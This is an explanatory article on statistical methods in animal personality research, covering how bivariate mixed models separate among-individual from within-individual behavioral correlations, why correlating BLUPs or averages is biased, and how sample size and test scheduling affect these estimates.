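Sometimes the software finds no stable solution, or returns a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Houslay and Wilson say this probably means there are too few data to answer the question, and does not justify going back to a simpler but invalid method. If researchers cannot get more data, Houslay and Wilson would sometimes accept the raw correlation, provided the researchers state the assumptions behind it. But by the bounds above, a raw correlation of 0.3 is compatible with almost any r_ind at typical repeatabilities.

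### Testing for a syndrome and reporting the result

Researchers should check that both behaviors are repeatable before testing r_ind. If individuals hardly differ in one of them, the formula for r_ind divides a covariance near zero by a variance near zero, and the result means very little.

With REML, the usual test for a syndrome compares a model that estimates both covariances with one that fixes C_ind at zero but still estimates C_e. Estimating C_e in both models keeps a within-individual correlation from being mistaken for a syndrome. If there is no syndrome, twice the difference between the models' log-likelihoods should follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For the haggis, the test gave P = 0.117, so the data do not rule out an r_ind of zero.

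In a Bayesian analysis, one can instead check whether the 95% interval for r_ind includes zero. For the haggis, the interval was −0.08 to 0.54. Houslay and Wilson warn that this check does not work for repeatability, because MCMCglmm only allows positive variances, so the interval would exclude zero even if individuals did not differ.

Readers learn more from the interval than from the test, because the haggis data are compatible with both no syndrome and a fairly strong one, and "not significant" describes only the first. A useful report gives both correlations and both repeatabilities with their intervals, along with the fixed effects and the numbers of animals and tests. Houslay and Wilson suggest a matrix with variances on the diagonal, covariances below it and correlations above it, so that readers can convert between covariances and correlations.

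Comparing correlations between groups requires an estimate of the difference between those correlations. If r_ind is significant in females but not in males, the sexes may still have the same correlation, particularly if there were fewer males. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated the differences between their groups' correlations, with intervals, as well as each group's correlation.

### Counts, more behaviors and more levels

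Normal distributions don't suit small counts or yes-or-no outcomes, so researchers use a *generalized* mixed model for these, in which the fixed effects and both deviations add up on an underlying scale. For a count of attacks, this scale is the logarithm of the expected count, so a deviation of 0.7 roughly doubles the expected number of attacks. The observed count varies around the expected count by chance. Because r_ind and r_e describe the underlying scale, they do not combine exactly into the raw correlation between the counts.

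The software handles r_e differently for counts. MCMCglmm automatically gives every test its own deviation on the underlying scale. In brms, `set_rescor` does not work for counts, but a term such as `(1 | q | row)`, where `row` is a different number for each test, adds the same kind of deviation.

A yes-or-no outcome contains less information. If a researcher records only whether a bird attacked, the data do not show how large the occasion deviations are on the underlying scale, so the researcher has to fix their variance at a conventional value, such as 1. The researcher can still estimate r_ind from repeated tests, but usually not very precisely.

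Time limits cause a different problem. In 9% of trials, the lizard had not emerged after 50 minutes, so Wu and colleagues stopped waiting and recorded its hiding time as 50 minutes. This makes the most cautious lizards look more alike than they are. Both packages can instead treat such a score as "at least 50 minutes".

With p behaviors, each of the two matrices contains p(p + 1)/2 separate variances and covariances. Three behaviors require estimating 12 in total, and six require 42. The amount of data therefore often limits how many behaviors one model can include.

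A trait with only one value per animal can also go into the model. Houslay and Wilson added each haggis's mating success for the season by fixing its residual variance near zero and its residual correlations at zero. Bolder haggis had higher mating success (r_ind = 0.66, standard error 0.09). Fixing the residual variance near zero treats all variation in the trait as lasting differences between animals. That is reasonable for lifetime reproductive success, but not for a hormone level measured once, which might have been different the next day.

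Animals often live in groups, which add another level. If some colonies have more food than others, and food makes birds both more aggressive and more exploratory, differences between colonies will increase r_ind. Adding `(1 | c | colony)` to the model gives colonies their own covariance matrix, and r_ind then describes birds within the same colony. The raw covariance becomes the sum of colony, individual and residual parts. A level for the date of the test can similarly remove the effects of conditions that all the animals shared that day, which would otherwise contribute to r_e.

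Any level added to the model needs enough groups. Wu and colleagues caught their lizards at four sites and included site in the model. This accounts for differences between sites, but a correlation estimated across only four sites would be nearly useless. With so few groups, many researchers fit group as a fixed effect instead.

### Averages, BLUPs and principal components

Bivariate models take some effort, and ecologists have often tried to get at r_ind by simpler means. One is to average each animal's scores over its m tests and correlate the averages. Averaging leaves the individual deviations unchanged but only reduces the occasion deviations. The covariance between the averages is C_ind + C_e/m, and each variance is V_ind + V_e/m. When both behaviors have repeatability R, the correlation between averages is therefore

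r_means = (R·r_ind + (1−R)·r_e/m) / (R + (1−R)/m)

The table below applies this to the earlier case in which R is 0.37, r_ind is −0.4 and r_e is 0.5.

| Tests per animal (m) | Correlation between averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −0.17 |
| 10 | −0.27 |
| 20 | −0.33 |
| 100 | −0.38 |

With two tests per animal, the correlation does not show the syndrome. With five, it has the right sign but less than half its true strength, and with 20 it is still noticeably too weak. Testing more animals does not reduce this error, because the number of animals does not appear in the formula.

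As another shortcut, researchers often fit a separate mixed model for each behavior, extract each animal's best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP) from both models, and correlate the BLUPs as if they were measurements. A BLUP is the model's predicted deviation for one individual. The model pulls each prediction toward the population mean because an animal's extreme average is partly due to chance. For example, a haggis whose boldness over four tests averages 1 unit above expectation gets a BLUP of about 0.70.

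Hadfield, Wilson and colleagues had already shown in *The Misuse of BLUP in Ecology and Evolution* (2010) that this kind of analysis often gives biased estimates and false confidence in them. When they took the uncertainty into account in long-term data on Soay sheep and great tits, the data no longer supported previously reported genetic trends over time. Houslay and Wilson list more than thirty later studies that still used BLUPs as data, some by researchers who acknowledged the problem.

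They demonstrated the problem with the haggis data:

| Method | r_ind estimate | 95% interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlating BLUPs from separate models | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 | 0.0019 |
| Bivariate model (REML) | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.58 | 0.117 |

Houslay and Wilson explain that each BLUP is an uncertain prediction, but the correlation test treats it as exact. Their estimates imply that the typical error of a BLUP is about 0.33 for both behaviors, which is large relative to the BLUPs' standard deviations of about 0.51 for boldness and 0.42 for exploration.

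BLUPs are biased in the same way as averages. When every animal has the same number of tests, the model multiplies each animal's average deviation in a behavior by the same factor, which does not change the correlation with anything else. Putting the haggis estimates into the formulas for averages with m = 4 gives a correlation of 0.34, the same value Houslay and Wilson found with BLUPs. Almost half of the covariance in this correlation is C_e/4. Even if r_ind were zero, the expected correlation between the BLUPs would be about 0.16, and in a large enough sample the test would be significant even though there was no syndrome.

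So the risk of a false positive depends mostly on r_e. If r_e were zero and all animals were tested equally often, the BLUPs of the two behaviors would be uncorrelated whenever r_ind was zero, and testing their correlation would not produce too many false positives. But this method would still underestimate the strength of a real syndrome, and its interval would be centered on the wrong value. Researchers would also have to estimate r_e to know whether it was zero.

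BLUPs are still useful for describing particular animals. Houslay and Wilson recommend them, for example, for identifying the boldest individuals or choosing animals for a further experiment. They also used BLUPs to plot the relationship between boldness and mating success, but took the slope of the line from the multivariate model.

Researchers who measure many behaviors often begin with *principal components analysis*, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most. They treat this component as the main axis of behavior and test whether animals' scores on it are repeatable. Houslay and Wilson object that a component calculated from raw scores mixes among-individual and within-individual variation, so it may not be the main way in which individuals differ.

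The opposite happens when r_ind = −0.4 and r_e = 0.5. The raw correlation is positive, so the first principal component is the sum of aggression and exploration. But more aggressive individuals tend to be less exploratory, so individuals vary most in the difference between the two behaviors and least in their sum. The difference has a repeatability of 0.62, while the sum has a repeatability of 0.19. A large study could still easily find the sum's repeatability significant, and a researcher might report the sum as the population's main personality axis.

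The remedy is to fit the multivariate model first and then calculate the principal components of the among-individual matrix. The first component is the combination of behaviors in which individuals differ most. Because every entry in the matrix is an estimate, this component can be very uncertain when there are few animals, so it needs an uncertainty interval just as r_ind does.

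## How much data the split needs, and the dispute over whether to attempt it

Even when a bivariate model is the right model, its estimate of r_ind can be very imprecise, as it was for the 80 haggis. In their 2012 reply to Dingemanse and colleagues, Garamszegi and Herczeg accepted the split in principle but objected that ecologists rarely have enough data for it. They added that nobody can measure two different behaviors at the same moment, and that r_e may differ between individuals, which the formula does not account for.

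### The 2012 simulation

Garamszegi and Herczeg used simulated data to support the argument about sample size. They set repeatability at 0.5 for both behaviors and the raw correlation at 0.3, values they considered realistic. In one version r_ind was 0.5 and r_e was 0.1, and in another they swapped the two values. These two versions are the top two rows of the table of invented cases above.

For each simulated study, they drew long-run averages for N individuals and then m pairs of scores around each individual's averages. They started with 30 individuals and 3 occasions, which they thought a researcher could manage, and then raised these to 300 individuals and 30 occasions, separately and together. They ran each combination 1,000 times. They also tried repeatabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and a version with both correlations at 0.3. For comparison, they calculated a raw correlation from one randomly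 chosen measurement of each behavior per individual.

With 30 individuals and 3 occasions, the estimates of r_ind varied widely and largely overlapped the raw correlations. With 300 individuals and 3 occasions, they varied less but were still inaccurate and hard to distinguish from the raw correlations. The estimates were close to the true correlations only with 300 individuals tested 30 times each, or 9,000 tests of each behavior. The number of occasions mattered less when repeatability was high, but r_ind and r_P are nearly equal in that case anyway. Garamszegi and Herczeg concluded that mixed models offer almost no improvement on raw correlations with the samples ecologists usually have.

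However, they used within-subject centering rather than bivariate models, predicting one behavior from each individual's average in the other behavior and from each day's deviation from that average. They then converted the test statistic for each slope into a correlation. When all individuals have the same number of tests, the slope for the averages equals the slope from an ordinary regression of averages on averages. With the usual N − 2 degrees of freedom, the conversion therefore gives the correlation between individuals' averages, which still contains some of r_e.

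With a repeatability of 0.5 and three occasions, the formula for averages gives 0.75·r_ind + 0.25·r_e. The expected correlation is 0.40 when r_ind is 0.5, and 0.20 when r_ind is 0.1. Both are halfway between the true value and the raw correlation of 0.30, however many individuals the researcher tests. Garamszegi and Herczeg reported that correlating BLUPs gave very similar results, as expected, because BLUPs have the same bias.

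A bivariate model does not have this bias in large samples. The table below compares the two methods for their four designs. The standard errors come from a large-sample approximation, so the true values would be somewhat larger in the smallest design.

| Individuals | Occasions | Expected correlation between averages (true r_ind 0.5 / 0.1) | Standard error of r_ind in a bivariate model (true r_ind 0.5 / 0.1) |
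|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.25 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.49 / 0.11 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.06 / 0.08 |
| 300 | 30 | 0.49 / 0.11 | 0.05 / 0.06 |

So half of their conclusion carries over to bivariate models. Thirty individuals tested three times are too few, because a standard error of 0.20 around an r_ind of 0.5 gives a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. But 300 individuals tested three times would be enough to tell an r_ind of 0.5 from one of 0.1, or from the raw correlation of 0.3. The need for 30 occasions came mostly from their method.

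Overlap with the raw correlations is also an odd reason to prefer the raw correlations. The raw correlation is 0.3 in both populations, so even a perfect estimate of it would not distinguish them. With small samples, the bivariate model gives a wide interval, so the researcher can at least see that the data are inconclusive. The raw correlation has a narrower interval, but that interval may be centered on the wrong value.

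### Two behaviors, two moments

A bird cannot explore a room and fight a rival at the same time. Garamszegi and Herczeg pointed out that researchers therefore measure such behaviors in separate trials, sometimes several months apart, even though behavior can change from one moment to the next. A bird tested for aggression in the morning and exploration in the afternoon might have explored differently in the morning. Pairing the two scores as if they came from one occasion assumes that the bird's state did not change between the trials.

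Shortening the gap creates a different problem, because the first test can affect the second. A bird that has just faced a rival may still be stressed when it enters the unfamiliar room. Garamszegi and Herczeg thought researchers could hardly solve both problems together, since one requires a long gap and the other a short one.

They also dismissed Dingemanse and colleagues' example, a 2011 study of green swordtails, a small freshwater fish. They read it as separating the levels only for several measures of aggression taken in the same trial. Jon Brommer, an evolutionary ecologist who joined the debate in 2013, described the same study as using two different behavioral tests, each repeated. He thought r_ind could be estimated despite the time between tests. If something unmeasured changes between the tests, he argued, any covariance it creates goes into the residual part, which is a reason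 to separate that part out.

Brommer was right about r_ind. It depends on long-run averages, so the two behaviors never have to share an occasion. The timing objection is much stronger against r_e, which exists only for scores taken while the bird is in the same state. What a researcher can estimate depends on the schedule:

| Schedule | r_ind | r_e |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests within an hour, repeated a month later | Yes | Yes, for states that last longer than the gap between the tests |
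| Tests two days apart, repeated a month later | Yes | Only for states that last for days |
| Aggression in March and April, exploration in May and June | Yes | No |
| Both tests within an hour, repeated the next day | Mixed with states that last overnight | Only for states that change overnight |
| Each behavior tested once | No | No |

For the first three schedules, the table assumes that no state lasts a month. In the third, the researcher should fix the residual covariance at zero, because no two scores are paired.

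The size of these errors depends on how quickly states fade. Suppose the correlation between a bird's states falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) each day, and the true r_e is 0.5. A researcher would find an r_e of about 0.46 if the tests were two hours apart, but only about 0.07 if they were two days apart. The residual correlation can therefore be close to zero just because the tests were too far apart.

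Sessions that are too close together cause errors in r_ind. Suppose the same birds have a repeatability of 0.37 for both behaviors and no syndrome, and their occasion deviations are due entirely to these fading states. If the researcher runs both tests together and repeats them the next day, r_ind will appear to be about 0.19. If the researcher waits a week, the error will be negligible. But some states last much longer than a week. Garamszegi later separated the two levels himself in wild collared flycatchers, and *Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations* reports that repeatability tended to be considerably higher within a year than between years. Several tests in one breeding season may therefore partly measure each male's state that season.

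The effect of one test on the next is more serious, because repeating the tests does not remove it. If every fight tired every bird equally, all exploration scores would fall by the same amount and the correlations would not change. But suppose each extra unit of aggression lowers the exploration score that follows by 0.3 units. Birds that are usually aggressive will then usually be tired when they explore. If the two behaviors were otherwise unrelated, equally variable and equally repeatable, r_ind and r_e would both be about −0.29.

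A researcher can avoid this by alternating the order of the tests. Nothing precedes the first test in a session, so the researcher can compare each bird's aggression when the fight came first with its exploration when the unfamiliar room came first. As long as no effect lasts from one session to the next, the covariance between these scores depends only on the birds' long-run averages.

### The fallback and the individual gambit

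Garamszegi and Herczeg suggested starting with a pilot study that repeatedly tests a few animals to estimate repeatability (R) and r_e. If R is high or r_e is low, researchers can concentrate on testing more animals. Otherwise, they should keep testing each animal several times. Where even a pilot is impractical, Garamszegi and Herczeg suggested establishing that the behaviors are repeatable, calculating each individual's average for each behavior, and assuming that the correlation between the averages represents r_ind.

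The advice to run a pilot is good, because r_e takes much less data to estimate than r_ind. Twenty birds tested four times each give a standard error of about 0.13 for an r_e near zero. But when R is 0.37, that error becomes 0.22 in the r_ind calculated from the formula, before counting the errors in R and r_P. It is better to analyze the pilot and the main study together in one bivariate model, which can use birds tested once as well as birds tested several times.

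The fallback without a pilot, showing that both behaviors are repeatable, is much weaker. It only shows that R is above zero for each behavior, so r_e can still strongly affect averages over a few tests. It also saves little work, because researchers must still measure both behaviors repeatedly. If they use the same animals for both, they already have the data for a bivariate model.

The fallback relies on the individual gambit. Brommer adapted the name from the *phenotypic gambit*, the older assumption that raw correlations can stand in for genetic ones. He thought the disagreement was over how confident one can be that the residuals of two behaviors are uncorrelated, not over the statistics.

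If the residuals of the two behaviors are uncorrelated, the gambit holds for the sign of r_ind, so a nonzero raw correlation is evidence of a syndrome. The gambit can fail when an unmeasured factor, such as food supply, changes between tests and affects both behaviors, or when measurement errors are correlated. Brommer considered correlated errors a clear risk with more subjective scoring. For example, an observer who expects a bold bird to be aggressive might score both behaviors too high on the same day. Brommer was most concerned that a positive residual correlation could hide a negative among-individual one.

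Both sides cited a meta-analysis by Garamszegi and colleagues, in which raw correlations tended to be stronger for more repeatable behaviors. Brommer considered this consistent with uncorrelated residuals, and Garamszegi and Herczeg thought it might justify neglecting r_e. The trend is weaker evidence than that because it can also arise when residuals are correlated. For two equally repeatable behaviors, the formula becomes r_P = r_e + R·(r_ind − r_e), so the raw correlation rises with R whenever r_ind is larger than r_e. An r_ind of 0.6 and an r_e of 0.3 would produce the same trend, but at R = 0.37 temporary states would account for more than 40% of the raw correlation.

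Brommer also cited a test of the phenotypic gambit. Cheverud (1988), in *A Comparison of Genetic and Phenotypic Correlations*, had compared 41 pairs of genetic and raw correlation matrices to see whether raw correlations could substitute for genetic ones, which are hard to estimate because they require large samples of relatives. Dochtermann (2011), in *Testing Cheverud's Conjecture for Behavioral Correlations and Behavioral Syndromes*, used published estimates to examine whether the substitution works for behavior. He found that raw and genetic correlations were strongly related, but that the raw correlations understated the size of the genetic ones.

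This supports using the raw correlation as a rough guide to the sign of the genetic one, but it does not show that the two are close for any particular pair of behaviors. Some of the agreement may also come from chance errors shared by the two estimates, because researchers often calculate both from the same animals. The comparison concerns the genetic correlation, r_A, so it tests the individual gambit only indirectly.

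Brommer and Kluen (2012), in *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird*, found a raw correlation with the same sign as the genetic one. Over three years they swapped blue tit nestlings between nests, so that relatives grew up apart, and studied 2,896 nestlings from 271 families. The genetic correlation between aggression when handled and docility was −0.75, the residual correlation −0.38 and the raw correlation −0.46. The heritabilities of the traits they studied ranged from 0.16 to 0.29. If both traits had a heritability of 0.2, the genetic part would contribute −0.15 to the raw correlation and the residual part −0.30. The raw correlation therefore matched the sign of the genetic one mainly because the residual correlation was also negative.

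Results for two small fish species are less favorable to the gambit. According to *Effect of Warming on Personality of Mosquitofish (Gambusia affinis) and Medaka Fish*, positive within-individual correlations produced the raw correlations between behaviors, while the intervals for the among-individual correlations all included zero. In medaka the among-individual estimates were close to zero (−0.02 to 0.02). In mosquitofish they ranged up to 0.36, and an interval that includes zero is not enough reason to call an estimate that large negligible, as the paper does.

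Nobody had tested the gambit directly when Brommer named it. In 2017, Brommer and Class concluded that raw correlations do capture the among-individual correlations underlying syndromes. The gambit is therefore a reasonable assumption when a researcher knows nothing else about two behaviors, but a poor one when an obvious state, such as hunger, affects both or a trade-off is expected, because Brommer had predicted it would fail under those conditions.

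### More individuals or more occasions

Suppose a researcher can afford T sessions in total, with one test of each behavior per session, and gives every individual m sessions. If both behaviors have repeatability R and the true correlations are close to zero, the standard error of r_ind is approximately

SE = √( (m + 2k + k²/(m−1)) / T ), where k = (1−R)/R

The standard error is smallest when m, the number of sessions per individual, equals 1/R, where R is repeatability. At a repeatability of 0.5, two sessions per individual are best, and at 0.37 the best number is about three. Any further sessions are better used to test more individuals. Behaviors with low repeatability need more sessions per individual because an individual's usual behavior is hard to estimate from a few tests. The next table shows different ways to divide 240 sessions.

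| Sessions per individual | Individuals | SE of r_ind at R = 0.37 | SE of r_ind at R = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 24 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

If the researcher doesn't know the repeatability, four sessions per individual would be close to the best choice in both columns. Two sessions are risky because they work well at R = 0.37 but badly at R = 0.15.

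A fuller version of the formula, which allows for nonzero correlations, gives a standard error of 0.16 for the haggis data, consistent with the published interval. The Etosha elephants illustrate the limit. Each had more than 100 weekly records, so their long-run averages were well known. The interval for r_ind between distance and turn-angle correlation was still wide, but it was already about as narrow as 35 perfectly measured pairs of values would allow.

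A researcher would need roughly 80 individuals with three sessions each to have about an 80% chance of detecting a true r_ind of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, assuming a repeatability of 0.37. Detecting an r_ind of 0.3 would require about 230 individuals. Many field studies are smaller than this, so Garamszegi and Herczeg's warning about sample size holds even though their simulation overstated the number of occasions.

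These formulas are only a starting point, because they assume normal scores and equal numbers of tests. If the data are counts, some tests are missing, or the model has additional levels, researchers can simulate their planned study. They choose plausible values for the repeatabilities and correlations, generate data with the planned numbers of animals and tests, and fit the model they intend to use. Repeating this several hundred times shows how wide the intervals will usually be and how often the model fails to fit. *A practical guide and power analysis for GLMMs* describes how to plan studies that use generalized mixed models, including how to choose a sampling scheme.

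Studies of how individuals differ in their response to the environment need a separate calculation, because the model must estimate a slope for each individual as well as an average. In *Quantifying individual variation in reaction norms*, van de Pol developed odprism, a program for comparing designs for these studies.

### A study that could not fit the model

In *Predation risk and abiotic habitat parameters affect personality traits in extremophile populations*, Sommer-Trembo, Petry and colleagues (2017) set out to compare behavioral syndromes in the peacock molly, a small fish, across six coastal lagoons in Brazil. They tested 178 wild females, 24 to 36 from each lagoon. They timed how long each fish took to leave a shelter, counted the squares it crossed in five minutes, and then measured how long it stayed near a small shoal. They repeated all three tests 14 to 16 hours later.

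They planned to use multivariate mixed models, but the scores for the three behaviors had distributions too different to combine in one model. Instead they calculated Spearman rank correlations within each lagoon, which they called a "more conservative approach" while acknowledging that it relied on the individual gambit. In half of the lagoons, bolder fish were also more active, with correlations above 0.55.

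The repeatabilities make these correlations hard to interpret as syndromes. Among the wild fish, repeatability was 0.13 for boldness, 0.19 for shoaling and zero for activity, and only the value for shoaling was statistically significant. If the repeatability of activity was really zero, the fish had no lasting differences in activity, and its whole correlation with boldness would have to come from their states during the tests. Garamszegi and Herczeg's fallback requires repeatable behaviors, so it would also have ruled out a syndrome involving activity. However, Sommer-Trembo and colleagues estimated repeatability across all the lagoons together, and it may have been higher in some of them.

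Behaviors with different distributions can still be analyzed jointly. Sommer-Trembo and colleagues used SPSS, but MCMCglmm and brms both allow a different distribution for each behavior. The schedule would still have caused problems, because the tests always came in the same order, one straight after another, and an earlier test could affect a later one. A state that lasted overnight would also have looked like a lasting difference between fish.

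There were also too few tests. With two sessions per fish and a repeatability of 0.15, the formula above gives a 95% interval of about ±0.7 for r_ind, even with all 178 fish in one model. Sommer-Trembo and colleagues also tested 78 fish after three months in the laboratory, where repeatability was higher, between 0.28 and 0.57. A joint model of those fish would have given an interval of about ±0.4, which is wide but narrow enough to detect a strong syndrome if the fish from all four lagoons shared it.

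## What the within-individual correlation contains

If the activity of the wild mollies had no repeatability, its correlation with boldness came from something a fish's tests had in common on the day. A well-fed fish might have left the shelter sooner and also swum more. The water might have been warmer for some fish than for others, or an observer might have scored some fish too high on both behaviors. A fish that had just spent a long time hiding might have been slower to start swimming. Any of these would produce a within-individual correlation, r_e, and the estimate alone does not show which did.

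### Four sources of residual covariance

If these sources act independently, their covariances add up to the residual covariance, C_e. A researcher can therefore investigate them one at a time by adding a covariate or changing the design and seeing how much C_e changes. C_e is a better guide than r_e because removing a source also shrinks the residual variances used to scale C_e into r_e.

To test for a shared state such as hunger, the researcher could weigh each great tit before every session and add the deviation from its own average weight as a fixed effect. Weight is only a rough guide to hunger, so a more convincing test is to feed each bird until it is full before a random half of its sessions. If hunger produces C_e, C_e should be much smaller in those sessions. The timing of a state can also help identify it. Mitchell, Beckmann and Biro (2021), in *Understanding the unexplained*,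 note that an animal's energy supply may change over hours or days, while the estrous cycle in mice lasts three to four days and regulates activity. If such a cycle were the cause, both behaviors would fluctuate with the same period.

The surroundings are easier to separate from a bird's own state when they affect many birds at once. A level for test date captures the covariance shared by all birds tested on the same day. Most of this covariance will come from the surroundings, although an observer who scored every bird too high that day would also add to it. The date level does not capture local conditions, such as the food supply on one bird's territory, so the researcher would have to measure those directly.

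To detect scoring errors that affect both behaviors, two people can independently score every session from video. If one person's aggression scores covary less with the other person's exploration scores than with their own exploration scores, shared scoring error probably explains the difference. Adding observer identity to the model takes less work, but it removes only each observer's average tendency to score high or low. Wilson (2018), in *How should we interpret estimates of individual repeatability?*, suggests controlling at least for variables of this kind, including time of day and test sequence.

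Calculations can also introduce errors. Wilson simulated a trait that depended on body mass and otherwise contained only random error, then divided it by a slightly inaccurate measurement of mass. The ratio had a repeatability of about 0.40, even though the animals had no lasting differences in the trait beyond those due to mass. When he instead analyzed the undivided trait with mass as a fixed effect, repeatability fell to about 0.01. With Wilson's numbers, dividing two such traits by the same measurement of mass would produce an r_ind close to 1 and an r_e of about 0.29, even if the errors in the two traits were unrelated.

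Alternating the order of the tests protects r_ind from carry-over and also lets the researcher measure how much carry-over contributes to r_e. In the earlier example of the tiring fight, r_e would be about −0.29 in sessions that began with the fight and zero in the others. The researcher should estimate r_e separately for each order, because adding test order as a fixed effect would remove only the average effect of coming second.

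Errors that affect only one score at a time weaken r_e because they increase the residual variances but add nothing to C_e. If half of each behavior's residual variance is such error, and the real changes in the two behaviors have a correlation of 0.8, r_e will be only 0.4. These errors do not weaken r_ind in the same way, because the model separates them from the individual variances. An r_ind of 0.6 and an r_e of 0.4 therefore do not show that the two behaviors are more closely linked among individuals than within them.

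### State, plasticity or statistical remainder

The researchers who disagreed over sample sizes also disagreed about what r_e means. Dingemanse and colleagues attributed it to changing states. Garamszegi and Herczeg thought it was worth studying in its own right and regarded it as a form of *plasticity*, an individual's ability to change its behavior in response to conditions.

Brommer objected to both interpretations. In the model, a residual is assumed to be a random deviation from the individual's own value, so he did not consider it a property of the individual. He thought the term "within-individual" could mislead people into believing the animal was adjusting its behavior. If birds become more aggressive in warm weather, temperature belongs in the model, and its effect is then no longer residual. He also saw no solid evidence that residual correlations between behaviors usually differ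 from zero. Two years later, Han and Dingemanse still interpreted the within-individual correlation biologically, as a correlation between changes in several behaviors of the same individual.

Brommer was right that r_e depends on the model. For example, adding month to the model of the Etosha elephants changed r_e even though the elephants' movements were the same. Wilson accepts that residual variance can reflect reversible plasticity but warns that it also contains measurement error and depends on the researcher's choice of model.

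Hunger affects a bird's behavior even when no one records it, but the model treats the effect as random because the researcher lacks the information to predict it. A 2015 review by Westneat, Wright and Dingemanse examined the biology hidden in residual variance. Mitchell and colleagues cite it for the suggestion that some of this variance comes from animals' responses to conditions the researcher did not observe or control.

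There is also evidence that some animals consistently have larger residuals than others. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which these differences persisted across separate blocks of tests, and others in which they were partly heritable. So the typical size of a bird's residuals can be a property of the bird, even if no single residual is.

### Moving a measured cause out of the residual

Suppose the researcher suspects that temperature affects both behaviors and records it at every test. A fixed effect of temperature assumes that all birds respond alike. A *random slope* allows each bird its own response. The model for aggression becomes

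x_jt = b_x + i_xj + (β_x + s_xj)·T_jt + e_xjt

with an equivalent equation for exploration. T is the temperature in standard deviations from its average, β_x is the average response, and s_xj is the difference between bird j's response and the average one. In brms, the researcher adds temperature to the fixed effects and replaces `(1 | p | bird)` with `(1 + temperature | p | bird)`. The among-individual matrix then has ten separate variances and covariances instead of three, so the model needs more data, with each bird tested at several temperatures.

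If all birds experience the same range of temperatures, leaving temperature out of the model adds β_x·β_y + cov(s_x, s_y) to the residual covariance. For example, if each standard deviation of warmth raises both behaviors by 0.4 units on average, the first term contributes 0.16. Including temperature as a fixed effect removes this term, but removing the second requires random slopes. The second term is the part of r_e closest to what Garamszegi and Herczeg wanted to study. Once the researcher measures the relevant condition, this term becomes a covariance among individuals. Birds whose aggression responds more strongly to warmth may also be the birds whose exploration responds more strongly.

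With random slopes, r_ind is no longer a single number. At temperature T, a bird's expected deviation in aggression is i_x + s_x·T, so the among-individual covariance and variance are

C_ind(T) = cov(i_x, i_y) + T·[cov(i_x, s_y) + cov(s_x, i_y)] + T²·cov(s_x, s_y)

V_ind,x(T) = var(i_x) + 2T·cov(i_x, s_x) + T²·var(s_x)

Dividing C_ind(T) by the square root of the product of the two variances gives r_ind at that temperature. Repeatability changes with temperature too, and a behavior may be repeatable only under some conditions.

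In an invented population, both behaviors have an individual variance of 1 and a slope variance of 0.36, and they are unrelated at the average temperature. Birds that are usually more aggressive become more exploratory than others as the weather warms, and birds that are usually more exploratory become more aggressive. If cov(i_x, s_y) and cov(s_x, i_y) are both 0.3 and all other covariances are zero, then

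r_ind(T) = 0.6T / (1 + 0.36T²)

The correlation is 0 at the average temperature, 0.44 at one standard deviation above it and −0.44 at one standard deviation below. A researcher who tested on warm days and one who tested on cold days would find opposite syndromes in the same birds.

In *Unifying individual differences in personality, predictability and plasticity*, a guide to fitting these models, O'Dea, Noble and Nakagawa (2021) warn that estimates of individual differences depend on where the researcher sets the intercept. The correlation between intercepts in the output is r_ind at T = 0. If the researcher enters temperature in degrees Celsius without centering it, this is the correlation at 0 °C, which may be colder than any of the tests. It is safer to report r_ind at several temperatures that the birds experienced.

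Individuals in nature do differ in how they respond. O'Dea and colleagues cite a marine snail in which bolder individuals responded less to changes in tide and temperature, and sticklebacks in which more exploratory fish acclimated more to a new environment. They also point out that a correlation between slopes needs careful interpretation, because if heat makes every animal less active, the animal with the highest slope is the one whose activity falls least. A researcher interested in the strength of the response should therefore correlate the absolute values of the animals' total slopes, calculated separately in each posterior sample to preserve the uncertainty.

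### Individuals with different residuals

If r_e differs between individuals, this is a smaller problem for r_ind than Garamszegi and Herczeg suggested. In the derivation, cov(e_x, e_y) is an average over all birds, so the birds need not have the same residual covariance. If all birds have the same number of tests, C_e is the average of their individual covariances, and C_ind is unaffected.

The interpretation of r_e is affected more. If half the birds have a within-individual correlation of 0.6, the other half have one of −0.6, and the variances are equal, r_e is zero. A researcher might then conclude that the two behaviors vary independently within birds, even though they are correlated in every bird.

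Ecologists have better tools for individual differences in residual variance. An ordinary mixed model gives every bird the same residual variance. O'Dea and colleagues describe a *double hierarchical model*, which adds a second regression. In its simplest form, this is

ln(V_e,j) = b_v + v_j

where V_e,j is bird j's residual variance and v_j is the bird's deviation from the population average on a logarithmic scale. Ecologists call animals with a small residual variance more *predictable*. The researcher can fit this model in brms by adding a formula for `sigma`, the residual standard deviation, with its own term for bird.

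Mitchell and colleagues collected 39 datasets on animal behavior and physiology, each with at least 20 individuals and five measurements per individual, and estimated how much the residual standard deviation varied between individuals. Across 64 estimates, this variation averaged 26% of the mean residual standard deviation (95% interval 21% to 31%) and ranged from 3% to 76%. At 26%, an animal one standard deviation above the population average in variability has residuals about 1.7 times as large as an animal one standard deviation below it. They call their results only indicative because they found the datasets through an informal search.

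One prediction from the work of Westneat and other researchers is that these differences should be larger in the field than in the laboratory if they arise mainly because some animals encounter more unrecorded changes in their surroundings than others. Mitchell and colleagues instead found that the relative differences were about 40% smaller in field studies. They suggest that uncontrolled conditions add a similar amount of variance to every animal's behavior, which makes the animals look more alike. The field studies also used different tests, so this comparison does not establish the cause.

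Animals that were predictable in one trait were only slightly more likely to be predictable in another. The average correlation was 0.14 (interval −0.02 to 0.29), based on 19 estimates from eight studies. Unstable states that affect many traits at once should produce a positive correlation, so the result only weakly supports this explanation.

The objection about r_e remains, because current bivariate versions of the double hierarchical model assume one residual correlation for all individuals. Under this assumption, a bird whose residuals are twice as large as another's in both behaviors must have four times the residual covariance. Mitchell and colleagues consider the assumption biologically unrealistic and likely to produce spurious results.

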